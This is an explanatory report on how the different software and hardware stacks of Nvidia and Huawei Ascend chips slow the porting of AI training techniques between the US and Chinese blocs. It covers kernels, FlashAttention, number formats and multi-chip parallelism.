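# Diverging AI hardware and software stacks as a barrier to catching up

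## The layers between an AI model and its chip

Developers train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips that do little besides the arithmetic these models need. In the United States and its partner countries, most of these chips come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Chinese developers long relied on Nvidia but are moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and other domestic designs, partly by choice and partly because American export controls block sales of Nvidia's best products to them. An accelerator works only with software that supports it. The chips, the links between them and all the software for training and running models make up a stack. A bloc is a group of countries whose developers share one supply of chips and software.

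If a laboratory in one bloc publishes a better way to train models, or someone leaks it, a laboratory in the other bloc, with different chips, may still be unable to use it quickly. It may own too few chips. Even if it has plenty, the technique may not run on its stack, or may run too slowly to be useful, until engineers port it, that is, adapt it to run there at a useful speed. How much they have to redo depends on which layers of the stack the technique involves.

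### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

The line of code `z = x.mm(y)` passes through all the layers. It appears in the quick-start example of Huawei's *TorchNPU*, a plug-in that lets the PyTorch software run on Ascend chips, and it multiplies two matrices, or grids of numbers. Each entry of z is the sum of the products of matching numbers in one row of x and one column of y. The matrices in the example are two by two, while a language model's have thousands of rows and columns, and most of the model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. An Nvidia user writes the same line and changes only the earlier command that places the matrices on the chip, from `.npu()` to `.cuda()`.

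PyTorch is a framework, the software in which researchers define and train models. To multiply two matrices, it checks which kind of chip holds them and hands the operation to the code that the chip's maker has registered. PyTorch's *Operator Registration* (2025), a guide for chipmakers, reports more than 3,500 built-in operations, including variants. A chipmaker new to PyTorch can start with a dozen or so basic ones and send the rest to the computer's ordinary processor, which returns the right answer slowly. A model can therefore appear to run on a new chip while the ordinary processor performs many of its operations.

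Nvidia's chips have their own entry in this routing system, while Huawei's plug-in uses a generic one that PyTorch keeps for new hardware. *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, by McMahon, who researched compute policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this matters because PyTorch's developers test and tune new features on Nvidia hardware first. The plug-in sits outside the main PyTorch code, and a Huawei engineer told a 2024 meeting in Shanghai that devices supported this way often become unstable because PyTorch's changes aren't automatically tested on them. Huawei also has its own framework, MindSpore, which doesn't use PyTorch.

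The chip's maker supplies most of the software below the framework. Nvidia provides CUDA, a platform for programming its GPUs that includes libraries and tools, and Huawei provides a counterpart for Ascend called CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks). Engineers write kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, and a compiler in each platform translates them into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's compiler is NVCC and Huawei's is BiSheng.

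Other compilers work on a longer stretch of a model and merge neighbouring operations, which reduces reads and writes to memory. A full model can gain a good deal from this, although a single matrix multiplication has nothing to merge. Huawei was late to support this kind of compiler. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested its training method on Ascend 910B chips and had to switch off PyTorch's merging compiler because Huawei's plug-in did not support it. Huawei now lists support from version 2.6.0 of the plug-in. Yet *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes a 16-chip Ascend machine whose software for running trained models still had no such compiler, so any operation or matrix shape outside the ready-made kernels ran step by step. This finding covers one machine and one release of fast-changing software, so it may soon be out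 of date.

The kernel for `mm` already exists. Nvidia ships its matrix-multiplication kernels in a library, cuBLAS, and many other neural-network kernels in cuDNN. Huawei's library is aclNN. *MindVL* (2025), a report on training image-and-text models on Ascend, compares the two platforms and finds that Huawei's covers the core functions but lacks many of the rarer operations. The library also chooses among kernels to suit the size of the matrices and the format in which the chip stores numbers. Much of a stack's speed depends on this choice. Nvidia credits an update to cuBLAS in CUDA 13.1 with speed-ups of up to four times in some work on mixture-of-experts models (a design explained below). Even with Nvidia's long experience, faults still occur. One type of grouped matrix multiplication can give wrong results on Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, the company's latest generations, according to the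 release notes for *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Update 1*.

After the library supplies a kernel, the runtime manages memory and puts the kernel in a queue, and the driver passes the work to the hardware. The software versions must be compatible across all these layers. TorchNPU 2.12.0 needs PyTorch 2.12.0, CANN 9.1.0, and the driver and firmware for the Ascend chip being used. The new features of CUDA 13.4 need a recent enough Nvidia driver.

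At the bottom layer, Nvidia's Tensor Cores or an Ascend chip's Cube Units do the multiplying. Neither can process a large matrix all at once, so the kernel cuts x and y into tiles, copies a few at a time into small, fast memory beside the arithmetic unit, multiplies them and writes the result back. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two procedures step by step. They are broadly the same, but on Ascend the programmer has to specify more of the copying and placement, so a fast kernel often has to be restructured, not just translated. Restructured kernels can perform very well. In the paper's tests, a 16-bit matrix multiplication reached about 324 trillion operations per second on one of the two dies of an Ascend 910C, or 85.5% of that die's theoretical peak.

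The table lists both companies' products at each layer. It adds the communication library, which is needed only for clusters.

| Layer | Function | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Defines and trains the model | PyTorch | PyTorch with TorchNPU, or MindSpore |
| Compiler | Turns kernel code into chip instructions | NVCC | BiSheng |
| Kernel library | Supplies ready-made kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | aclNN |
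| Communication library | Moves data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime and driver | Manage memory and start kernels | CUDA Runtime, Nvidia driver | Ascend Runtime, Ascend driver |
| Chip | Does the arithmetic | GPU with Tensor Cores | Ascend with Cube Units |

As far as software is concerned, a technique made up entirely of operations like `mm` could therefore move to the other bloc within the month. But new techniques regularly need a kernel that the other bloc's library lacks. According to *CANN Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written kernels with a corresponding author at Huawei, each new family of models brings new variants of attention, the operation that relates each token (a word or piece of a word) to others in the text. Engineers then have to divide the work into tiles and schedule it again for Ascend.

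### CUDA, CANN and the other stacks

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 for scientific computing. The software was free and ran on gaming cards that people already owned. By 2012, Nvidia had spent five years helping scientists move their programs to CUDA. That year, researchers used it to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped set off the deep-learning boom.

CANN is more than a decade younger. The research organisation Epoch AI dates its first release to 2018, while an earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), gives 2019. According to a Huawei keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), the company released its first Ascend chip, the 310, in 2018 and the 910 in 2019, so on either date CANN came out at about the same time as the first Ascend chips.

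CANN is eleven or twelve years younger than CUDA but need not be that far behind, since Huawei's engineers could study a finished example. CUDA's longer life has mostly given it more kernels and more users who have already met a given fault and posted a fix. McMahon found busy discussions on Nvidia's developer forum in 2025 and months of near silence on Huawei's. Epoch AI still judges CANN to be years behind CUDA in 2026.

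Other chipmakers have tried to make their chips accept CUDA code, but Huawei chose not to. Its rotating chair, Eric Xu, argued that heavy spending on compatibility would be lost if CUDA one day became unavailable, according to TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*. Huawei must therefore supply every layer itself or persuade others to help. In 2025 Xu promised to publish the source code of most of CANN by the end of that year. For the compiler and the virtual instruction set, Huawei would open only the interfaces. CUDA is free to use, but Nvidia keeps most of its source code closed.

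Both sides have other stacks. Google programs its TPUs mainly through its own framework, JAX, and a compiler called XLA. Amazon supplies a software kit called Neuron for its Trainium chips. AMD sells GPUs with a platform called ROCm, whose programming interface closely resembles CUDA's. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, has its own software, called Neuware. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so a stack that cannot run CUDA code can still support frontier work, provided it is good and has enough people maintaining it.

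### Training stages, mixture-of-experts models and two formulas

Training begins with pre-training, the largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by training it on worked examples or rewarding correct answers. Inference means running the finished model. These stages place different demands on the stack. Inference needs kernels only for the forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training also needs kernels for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. Post-training by reward needs both good inference software and good training software, because the model has to produce answers before they can be scored.

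Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Each token therefore uses far fewer parameters than the model has in total. This reduces the arithmetic but spreads the work across experts and often across chips. Yu lists this routing among the least-covered parts of the Ascend software for running language models.

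The arithmetic of a training run follows from a simple count:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. This estimate leaves out some of the arithmetic in attention, which grows with the length of the text, but it is close enough for most comparisons. Training a small mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, on 20 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A model that used all 10 billion parameters for every token would need ten times as many.

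How long that takes depends on how much of the cluster's speed the run puts to use. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = the model's calculations per second ÷ the cluster's theoretical maximum

Suppose the cluster has 100 chips, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, for a total of 3 × 10¹⁶, and processes 2 million tokens per second. The model's own calculations take 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the MFU is 40%. The run lasts 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. MFU is relative to the chip's own peak, so a slow chip at 50% may well do less work than a fast one at 30%.

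### Too few chips, slower chips and different software

A laboratory can be held back by having too few chips, slower chips, or chips that need different software. Discussions of Chinese AI often conflate these problems, which is easy to do because they can slow a run by the same amount. In the example, halving the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, or the MFU makes the run take 20,000 seconds, so the cause cannot be identified from its length alone. The remedies have little in common, because producing more chips does not supply a missing kernel, and even a perfect kernel library does not help a laboratory that cannot get chips.

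Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 separate manufacturing from software. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. On paper, each Ascend chip has roughly a seventh of the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip, so Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. That figure reflects hardware alone, and any loss from Huawei's CANN software would widen the gap. Blablová and Rahman also treat manufacturing and software as separate bottlenecks, and think low production volume is probably the main reason that Western chips dominated Chinese AI.

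Both software and hardware affect MFU. It falls when kernels are poor, but also when a chip's memory or its links to other chips are too slow to keep the arithmetic units busy. A low MFU on Ascend is therefore not evidence against CANN unless better code later raises the figure on the same machines.

Software also causes a delay that MFU does not measure, because it occurs before the run begins. This porting lag is the time between a technique working on one stack and working at useful speed on another. During the lag, a laboratory using the second stack may be unable to use the technique properly, even if it has all the chips it wants. Extra chips can make up for a low MFU, but they do much less to shorten the lag, which depends mainly on the engineers, and increasingly the AI tools, available to write the kernels.

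Whether any of this keeps a bloc behind depends on how catching up is measured, and the measure that matters is what models can do. If one bloc's best models reach a given level of ability eight months after the other's, the lag is eight months. The bloc is catching up if that lag shrinks, say to five months a year later, but not if its models improve quickly and stay eight months behind.

On this definition, if every borrowed technique arrives two months late, the follower stays two months behind on whatever it borrows rather than falling further behind with each one, provided that its engineers can port several techniques at once. A bloc that only copies would therefore lag by at least two months, while a bloc with ideas of its own could lag by less. Porting would widen the lag only if ports took longer and longer, or if they used up so much of the engineers' time that the bloc's own research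 slowed down.

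## Why kernels and number formats do not carry over between chips

Most of the work in a port is in the kernels. A line-by-line translation of a CUDA kernel can produce correct results on an Ascend chip and still be slow, because the original kernel organizes its computation around the compute units and memories of an Nvidia GPU.

### Threads on a GPU, separate units on an Ascend chip

A GPU contains many small processors, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. The A100 of 2020 has 108 and its successor, the H100, has 132. The programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of that thread on different data, in groups of 32 called warps. When one warp waits for data, the hardware switches to another that is ready, so even a simple kernel keeps the processor fairly busy. Each multiprocessor also has Tensor Cores for matrix multiplication, which can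 exchange data with the ordinary arithmetic units through fast memory inside the multiprocessor.

Each of the Ascend 910's two dies has 24 Cube cores for matrix multiplication and 48 Vector cores for element-by-element work such as exponentials, according to *AMLA*, a 2025 Huawei paper by Liao, Hu and colleagues. The two kinds of core have physically separate memories. A result from a Cube core can reach a Vector core only through global memory (the chip's main memory and the large cache in front of it).

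In AscendC, Huawei's language for kernels, the programmer plans how data moves. *AscendCraft* (Wen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides a kernel into CopyIn, Compute and CopyOut stages. The CopyIn stage brings data from global memory into a buffer on the chip. The programmer allocates the buffers, some of which accept data only at multiples of 32 bytes, and links the stages with queues. Copying units and arithmetic units can run at the same time, but only if the programmer has allocated enough buffer space.

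Suppose that copying a tile of data takes 2 microseconds and computing on it takes another 2. With one buffer, each copy has to wait for the previous computation to finish, so 100 tiles take 400 microseconds. With two buffers, the next tile is copied while the Vector core works on the current one, and the same result takes 202 microseconds. A GPU hides part of the wait by switching warps, so a kernel written for a GPU may contain no code for this overlap. *CANN Bench* gives a similar reason for not reusing test tasks written for CUDA, noting that CANN has different tiling rules and a different set of buffers.

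### The mathematics of FlashAttention

FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, shows which part of a technique is mathematics and which part is hardware. For a text of N tokens, attention starts from three matrices, Q, K and V (queries, keys and values), each with N rows of d numbers. A typical d is 128. The calculation has three steps:

S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S)

O = PV

S holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, which gives positive weights that add up to one. Each row of O is then a weighted average of the rows of V.

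The score matrix S is too large for a chip's fast memory. With 8,192 tokens, it has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes in a 16-bit format, while a multiprocessor on the A100 has 192 kilobytes of fast memory. Standard kernels therefore wrote S and P to main memory and read them back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by tiling. Its kernel loads a block of keys and values, uses the scores for that block immediately and never stores the full matrix.

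Softmax seems to rule this out, since it needs the sum over the whole row. The solution is to keep a running maximum m, a running sum ℓ and an unfinished output O for each query, and to correct them whenever a new block j arrives. In the form that later versions use:

mⱼ = max(mⱼ₋₁, largest score in Sⱼ)

ℓⱼ = e^(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) · ℓⱼ₋₁ + sum of e^(Sⱼ − mⱼ)

Oⱼ = e^(mⱼ₋₁ − mⱼ) · Oⱼ₋₁ + e^(Sⱼ − mⱼ) · Vⱼ

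After the last block, O divided by ℓ is the exact result. Subtracting the maximum keeps the exponentials within range, since e⁸⁹ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number.

In a small example, a query has only two keys, one in each block. The first has a score of 1 and a value of 10, and the second has a score of 3 and a value of 20. After the first block, m = 1, ℓ = 1 and O = 10. The second block raises m to 3, so the old ℓ and O are multiplied by e⁻² = 0.135. Now ℓ = 0.135 + 1 = 1.135 and O = 1.35 + 20 = 21.35, and the answer is O / ℓ = 21.35 / 1.135 = 18.8. Ordinary softmax over both scores gives the same number.

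The formulas are the same on any chip, and anyone who has read the paper can use them, but the gain in speed depends on the chip. When Dao and colleagues tested a GPT-2 model on an A100, their method took 7.3 milliseconds, compared with 41.7 for the standard one. It did more arithmetic (75.2 billion operations against 66.6 billion) because it recalculates scores in the backward pass, but it moved only 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3. This traffic grows as N²d²/M, where M is the size of the fast memory, so the best block size and the saving both change with the hardware. The engineer also has to decide which of the chip's units does each step, where to keep intermediate results and which steps run at the same time. Dao and colleagues warned that every new variant of attention would need its own CUDA kernel, and that such kernels might not transfer even from one GPU design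 to another.

### A rewrite for each Nvidia generation

*FlashAttention-2* (2023) divided work among warps more effectively and reached 230 trillion operations per second on the A100, 73% of the chip's peak. The same code ran unchanged on the H100 at up to 335 trillion, but the H100's peak is about three times the A100's, so the code wasted most of the new chip's advantage. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) put its utilisation on the H100 at 35%, compared with 80 to 90% for good matrix-multiplication kernels.

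The H100's Tensor Cores can multiply while other units do other work, and a separate unit copies data. FlashAttention-2 used neither feature. Shah and colleagues wrote a kernel in which some warps only copy data and others only do arithmetic. They also made two groups of warps alternate, so that one group computes its softmax while the other multiplies. In one test, the alternation alone raised the speed from 570 to between 620 and 640 trillion operations per second. The finished kernel reached 740 trillion, or 75% of the chip's peak. It appeared about two years after the H100, although Nvidia's cuDNN library already had fast attention for that chip.

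The overlap matters because exponentials are slow. With d = 128, each score needs 512 matrix-multiplication operations and one exponential. The H100 is 256 times slower at exponentials than at matrix arithmetic, so the exponentials take half as long as the multiplication. In the next generation, Blackwell, Nvidia doubled the speed of each multiprocessor's Tensor Cores but did not speed up the B200's exponential unit. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 128-by-128 tile now needs 1,024 clock cycles for the multiplication and 1,024 for the exponentials.

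The kernel therefore computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units. It also skips the correction of O unless the maximum has risen enough to push the correction factor above 256, and the final division still gives the right result. It reached 1,613 trillion operations per second on the B200, 71% of the peak. The older kernel cannot run on the B200, because Blackwell chips do not accept the H100's matrix instructions.

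So even the mathematics is not entirely portable. Anyone can copy the polynomial, but it helps only on a chip where exponentials are the bottleneck. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes them at twice the B200's rate (*FLAMIA*, 2026), which weakens the case for using the polynomial there. Consumer Blackwell chips lack the memory that the data-centre models have for Tensor Core results, and according to *MpFA* (2026), kernels written for the consumer chips cannot fully use the data-centre ones. Even on the B200, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average within about six months, in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*.

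Writing the fastest Nvidia kernels is more like programming Ascend than it first appears. Programmers now assign roles to groups of threads, manage the Tensor Cores' memory by hand and plan which operations overlap, much as they would in AscendC. Their skills carry over better than their code because the chips' units, speeds and memory sizes differ, so a schedule that balances the work on one chip leaves parts of another idle.

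### FlashAttention on Ascend

*FastAttention* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes what its team, from Huawei and Shandong University, believes was the first version of FlashAttention-2 for Ascend chips. The paper came out fifteen months after the FlashAttention-2 paper, though that gap does not show how long the engineers worked. The team began with a fairly direct port that kept the GPU version's small blocks. This port ran 2.55 to 7 times as fast as plain attention when both ran on an Ascend 910B.

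Small blocks suit a GPU, but on Ascend each block requires another handover between the Cube and Vector cores through the shared cache. The team therefore used larger blocks to reduce handovers, and split them only inside the Cube core, to fit its inner buffers. This version ran 3.65 to 10.7 times as fast as plain attention and roughly one and a half times as fast as the direct port, so a laboratory that stopped once its code worked would have given up about a third of the speed. The paper doesn't compare this version with a GPU running the same kernel, so its results show how much the redesign helped but not how Ascend compares with Nvidia.

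A year later, Liao and colleagues studied a harder case, multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had introduced. It saves memory by storing keys and values in compressed form, but its output is much wider, with 512 numbers per row instead of 128. For 128 rows at 4 bytes per number, O takes up 256 kilobytes. Two Vector cores share O, so each would have to hold 128 kilobytes of it in a 192-kilobyte buffer, along with its other data. In practice O doesn't fit, so for every block the kernel has to read it from global memory, correct it and write it back. Reading the old O and the new product and writing the sum moves 768 kilobytes per block, more than the 576 kilobytes taken up by the block of 512 keys itself.

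On Nvidia chips, the same wide output has to fit into a multiprocessor's registers, its fastest memory, which total 256 kilobytes. DeepSeek's own kernel for these chips, FlashMLA, therefore handles 64 rows at a time on an intricate alternating schedule. This approach would not solve the problem on Ascend, where the bottleneck is the path between two kinds of core.

Liao and colleagues found a way to correct O without moving it. A 32-bit floating-point number stores its exponent, a power of two, starting at bit 23. Adding 1 to the exponent doubles the number, so multiplying by 2ⁿ is the same as treating the bits as an integer and adding n × 2²³. The Ascend chip can do such additions directly in global memory. The correction factor is rarely an exact power of two, so the kernel rounds it to a power of two and multiplies the weights P, which the Vector core is already processing, by the remaining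 factor. A further small correction compensates for rounding errors, and in the paper's tests the results were as accurate as those of ordinary FlashAttention.

The kernel reached 614 trillion operations per second on the Ascend chip, 86.8% of the chip's peak. The GPU in the comparison reached at most 67.4% of its higher peak of 989 trillion. The Ascend chip took between 4% and 17% longer than the GPU across all twelve tests. That gap is small given that the Ascend chip's peak is almost 30% lower, which suggests that good kernels can make up for much of the difference in hardware speed. Huawei ran the comparison itself and tested only one operation.

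| Chip | Kernel | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FlashAttention-2 | 230 | 73% | *FlashAttention-2* |
| H100 | FlashAttention-2, unchanged | 335 | about 35% | *FlashAttention-2*, Shah and colleagues |
| H100 | FlashAttention-3 | 740 | 75% | Shah and colleagues |
| B200 | FlashAttention-4 | 1,613 | 71% | Zadouri and colleagues |
| Ascend 910 | AMLA | 614 | 86.8% | Liao and colleagues |

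The Ascend row is for latent attention during inference and the others are for ordinary attention, so only the Nvidia rows are directly comparable with each other. Both Ascend papers cover only inference. Training also requires the backward pass, which has five matrix multiplications per block, compared with two in the forward pass, and must keep more intermediate results in on-chip memory.

### Training in 8 bits, and doing without

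A kernel also depends on the number format, the way a chip stores numbers. For years, most laboratories trained models in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The usual 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, has four bits for the exponent and three for the fraction. An 8-bit integer, INT8, is a whole number from −128 to 127. Before converting a group of values to either 8-bit format, software divides them by a common scale so that they fit the range.

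FP8 and INT8 lose different things. Take a group whose largest value is 100:

| Original value | Stored in FP8 | Stored in INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.307 | 0 |

INT8 has evenly spaced steps, so it represents large values more precisely than FP8 but rounds the smallest ones to zero. FP8 preserves both large and small values, with an error of a few per cent. Training produces values of very different sizes, especially in the backward pass, so FP8 is the more natural choice for training.

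Using fewer bits also makes computation faster. The H100's Tensor Cores do twice as many FP8 operations per second as 16-bit ones, but a whole kernel gains less because the exponentials get no faster. Shah and colleagues reached close to 1,200 trillion operations per second in FP8, about 1.6 times their 16-bit result. They also had to rework the kernel, because the H100 accepts 16-bit matrices in either of two memory layouts but FP8 matrices in only one, and because the result of the first multiplication comes out in an arrangement that the second cannot use directly. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the FP8 speed-up is unavailable on chips from the A100's generation or earlier.

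DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. It used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplication. According to the company's technical report, the engineers gave each group of 128 activations (the values passing through the model) and each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale, so that an extreme value would reduce precision only within its group or block. They also found that the H800's Tensor Cores keep only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long rows of FP8 products, so after every 128 products they moved the partial sum to the ordinary cores and continued there in 32 bits. Attention and a few other sensitive parts stayed in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (the error in predicting the next token) stayed within 0.25% of a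 BF16 run.

Giving small groups of values their own scales can work on other chips, but the fix for inaccurate additions is specific to the H800. It is practical there because Tensor Cores and ordinary cores exchange data inside the multiprocessor. On a chip built like the Ascend 910, the partial sums would have to travel through global memory, so engineers would need a different fix or Cube cores that add more accurately.

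The problem does not arise on the Ascend 910C, which has no native FP8 arithmetic. A laboratory can train in BF16 instead, which is safe and familiar but slower. If the multiplications that could have run in FP8 take 60% of a 16-bit run, and FP8 would halve their time, the FP8 run would take 70% as long. The 16-bit run would therefore take 43% longer than the FP8 run on otherwise equal chips. Any activations that DeepSeek's method would have stored in 8 bits would also take twice the space.

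For inference, engineers usually convert the finished model to INT8, which the 910C does support. DeepSeek published V3's parameters in FP8, so an Ascend user has to convert them to either BF16 or INT8. In BF16 they occupy about 1.34 terabytes, and an Ascend 910 with two 64-gigabyte dies holds 128 gigabytes, so the parameters alone need at least eleven such chips in BF16 and six in INT8. For INT8, the engineers must choose scales that preserve small values, then test whether the converted model still answers as well. Huawei has served DeepSeek's models in INT8 and reported little loss of accuracy. Training in INT8 is much harder, because small values in the backward pass can vanish as the 0.3 did in the table.

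Most of this disadvantage comes from slower hardware, which more chips could make up for. Only the conversion, the extra tests and the separate INT8 kernels are porting work.

### Competing 8-bit and 4-bit formats

Huawei's Ascend 950 series supports FP8 natively. In the 2025 keynote that announced the series, Eric Xu also listed MXFP8 and MXFP4, which come from an open standard that Nvidia helped write, and HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format. HiF8 uses more bits for the fraction when numbers are near one and fewer when they are very large or very small, which gives it a wider range than ordinary FP8.

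Nvidia's Blackwell chips also support MXFP8 and MXFP4, along with Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4. Apart from the sign, both 4-bit formats can store only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so each block of values is multiplied by a shared scale to represent other numbers. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 values, which must be a power of two, while NVFP4 has one for every 16, stored as an FP8 number.

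If the largest value in a group is 10, NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.625 and store it as 6 × 1.625 = 9.75. MXFP4 scales must be powers of two, so the nearest values it can store are 8 and 12. NVFP4 uses slightly more memory, 4.5 bits per value against 4.25 once the scales are included. *MpFA* chose NVFP4 for its attention kernels because the smaller groups and finer scales suited the data better.

If Western laboratories settle on NVFP4 and Chinese ones on Huawei's formats, the split would return. A model trained to tolerate one format's rounding may do worse in another. Converting the model also rounds its values a second time. In a conversion from NVFP4 to MXFP4, for example, two neighbouring groups with scales of 1.625 and 0.75 would have to share one scale, which must be a power of two. The kernels would differ as well, since each format needs its own code for loading and applying the scales.

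The shared formats offer a way around this, and Chinese developers have shown some interest in them. DeepSeek trained V3.1, released in August 2025, with FP8 scales limited to powers of two, as in the open standard, and said the format was meant for the coming generation of Chinese chips. A model in this format works on both Blackwell and the Ascend 950. How much of a barrier formats create therefore depends partly on which ones laboratories choose, but laboratories cannot change the layout of Cube and Vector cores in a finished chip.

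### What a new chip removes and what it brings back

The Ascend 950 removes the most obvious obstacle by adding FP8 units. A laboratory that has these chips can follow a published FP8 recipe without first converting it to 16-bit or INT8. In the keynote, Xu also promised changes to how engineers program the chip. The Vector units can run code written as many parallel threads, as on a GPU, and the chip can fetch data from memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. Both changes should help with irregular operations, where a GPU programmer relies on threads that each fetch a little data from a different place.

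New units also need new kernels. In 2026 *CANN Bench* covered 16-bit, 32-bit and integer kernels on the older Ascend 910B2, and still listed FP8, HiF8 and the 4-bit formats as planned additions. The list describes a benchmark, not Huawei's whole library, but it gives an idea of how many kernels have to be written or checked again. Not all existing kernels will stay fast on new chips, either. Liao and colleagues divided the Cube core's 512-kilobyte buffer into seven parts of 72 kilobytes, which works only for that buffer size and that ratio of arithmetic to memory speed.

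Nvidia's customers also have to rewrite kernels for each new generation of chips (FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% utilization on the H100), but they have more help. Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research and Together AI all worked on FlashAttention-4 with Nvidia, and the code behind *FLAMIA* comes from the Russian company Yandex. By contrast, everyone who wrote the AMLA paper works at Huawei. Tools such as TileLang, a higher-level language for writing kernels, and AI models that write kernels may reduce the number of specialists needed. For now, a Chinese laboratory that buys the 950 and keeps its 910Cs needs two sets of fast kernels for Ascend alone, and a third if it still trains on Nvidia chips.

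## What changes when thousands of chips train together

A fast kernel makes good use of one chip, but a model like DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to fit on one. Training also requires storing gradients (which show how to adjust each parameter) and the optimizer's running averages. Engineers therefore spread the model and its training data over hundreds or thousands of chips, which exchange results throughout every training step. A port also needs a good way to divide the work, and the fastest way depends on the interconnect, the links that carry data between chips.

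### Four ways to divide a training run

In data parallelism, every chip or group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the text. After each step the copies combine their gradients, which keeps them identical. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One chip computes the first few layers and passes the result to the next chip. Later chips sit idle until the first results reach them. Engineers call this idle time a bubble, and they shrink it by cutting each batch of text into small pieces that pass through the chips one after another.

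Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. To compute `z = x.mm(y)`, one chip can hold the left half of y and another the right half, and each produces half of z. The chips must exchange results inside every layer, so they need very fast links. Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token travels to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back.

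Large runs combine these methods. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs and divided the layers into 16 stages of 128 GPUs each, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Within a stage, it spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. It saved enough memory in other ways to train without tensor parallelism, which the report calls "costly".

### The traffic in one mixture-of-experts layer

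Suppose a chip holds 4,096 tokens, each represented by 7,168 numbers, as in V3. Each token goes to eight experts, and each number takes up one byte:

4,096 × 7,168 × 8 × 1 byte ≈ 235 MB

Blablová and Rahman list an interconnect bandwidth of 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for the H100 and 392 GB/s for the Ascend 910B. At those speeds, sending the tokens takes about 0.26 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.60 milliseconds on the Ascend chip. Returning the results takes twice as long, because they usually use two bytes per number. Both transfers happen in every mixture-of-experts layer. The gap between the chips comes from the hardware, and software cannot raise a link's speed above its limit.

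Real transfers are slower than the listed figures suggest. Nvidia's 900 GB/s counts both directions, so an H100 can send at only 450 GB/s. The figure also applies only between GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection. In DeepSeek's H800 clusters, NVLink connects only the eight GPUs within each server. Between servers, each GPU has a 400-gigabit InfiniBand link that carries 50 GB/s, so the same 235 MB would take 4.7 milliseconds. Every transfer also has a start-up delay, and when the model routes many tokens to the same expert, the other chips wait for the one that holds it.

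### Hiding the traffic behind calculation

A chip can calculate while data is travelling. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's next generation of models, describes a kernel that splits the experts into small groups called waves. Once the tokens for one wave have arrived, the chip starts on them while the next wave's tokens are still on their way and the previous wave's results are going back. The traffic can disappear entirely behind the calculation if

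C / B ≤ V_comp / V_comm

where C is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its interconnect bandwidth, V_comp the number of operations and V_comm the number of bytes to move. For each token sent to one expert, the largest V4 model performs 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes (h for the trip out and 2h for the return). Here h is the number of values per token and d is the expert's inner width, 3,072. The h cancels out, which leaves a limit of 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte.

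With experts of that width, the chip in the example must perform 4.3 trillion operations and move 705 MB in total. The table uses each chip's 16-bit peak speed and the bandwidths given above.

| Chip and link | Calculation | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 900 GB/s | 4.4 ms | 0.8 ms |
| Ascend 910B, 392 GB/s | 11.5 ms | 1.8 ms |
| H100 between servers, 50 GB/s | 4.4 ms | 14.1 ms |

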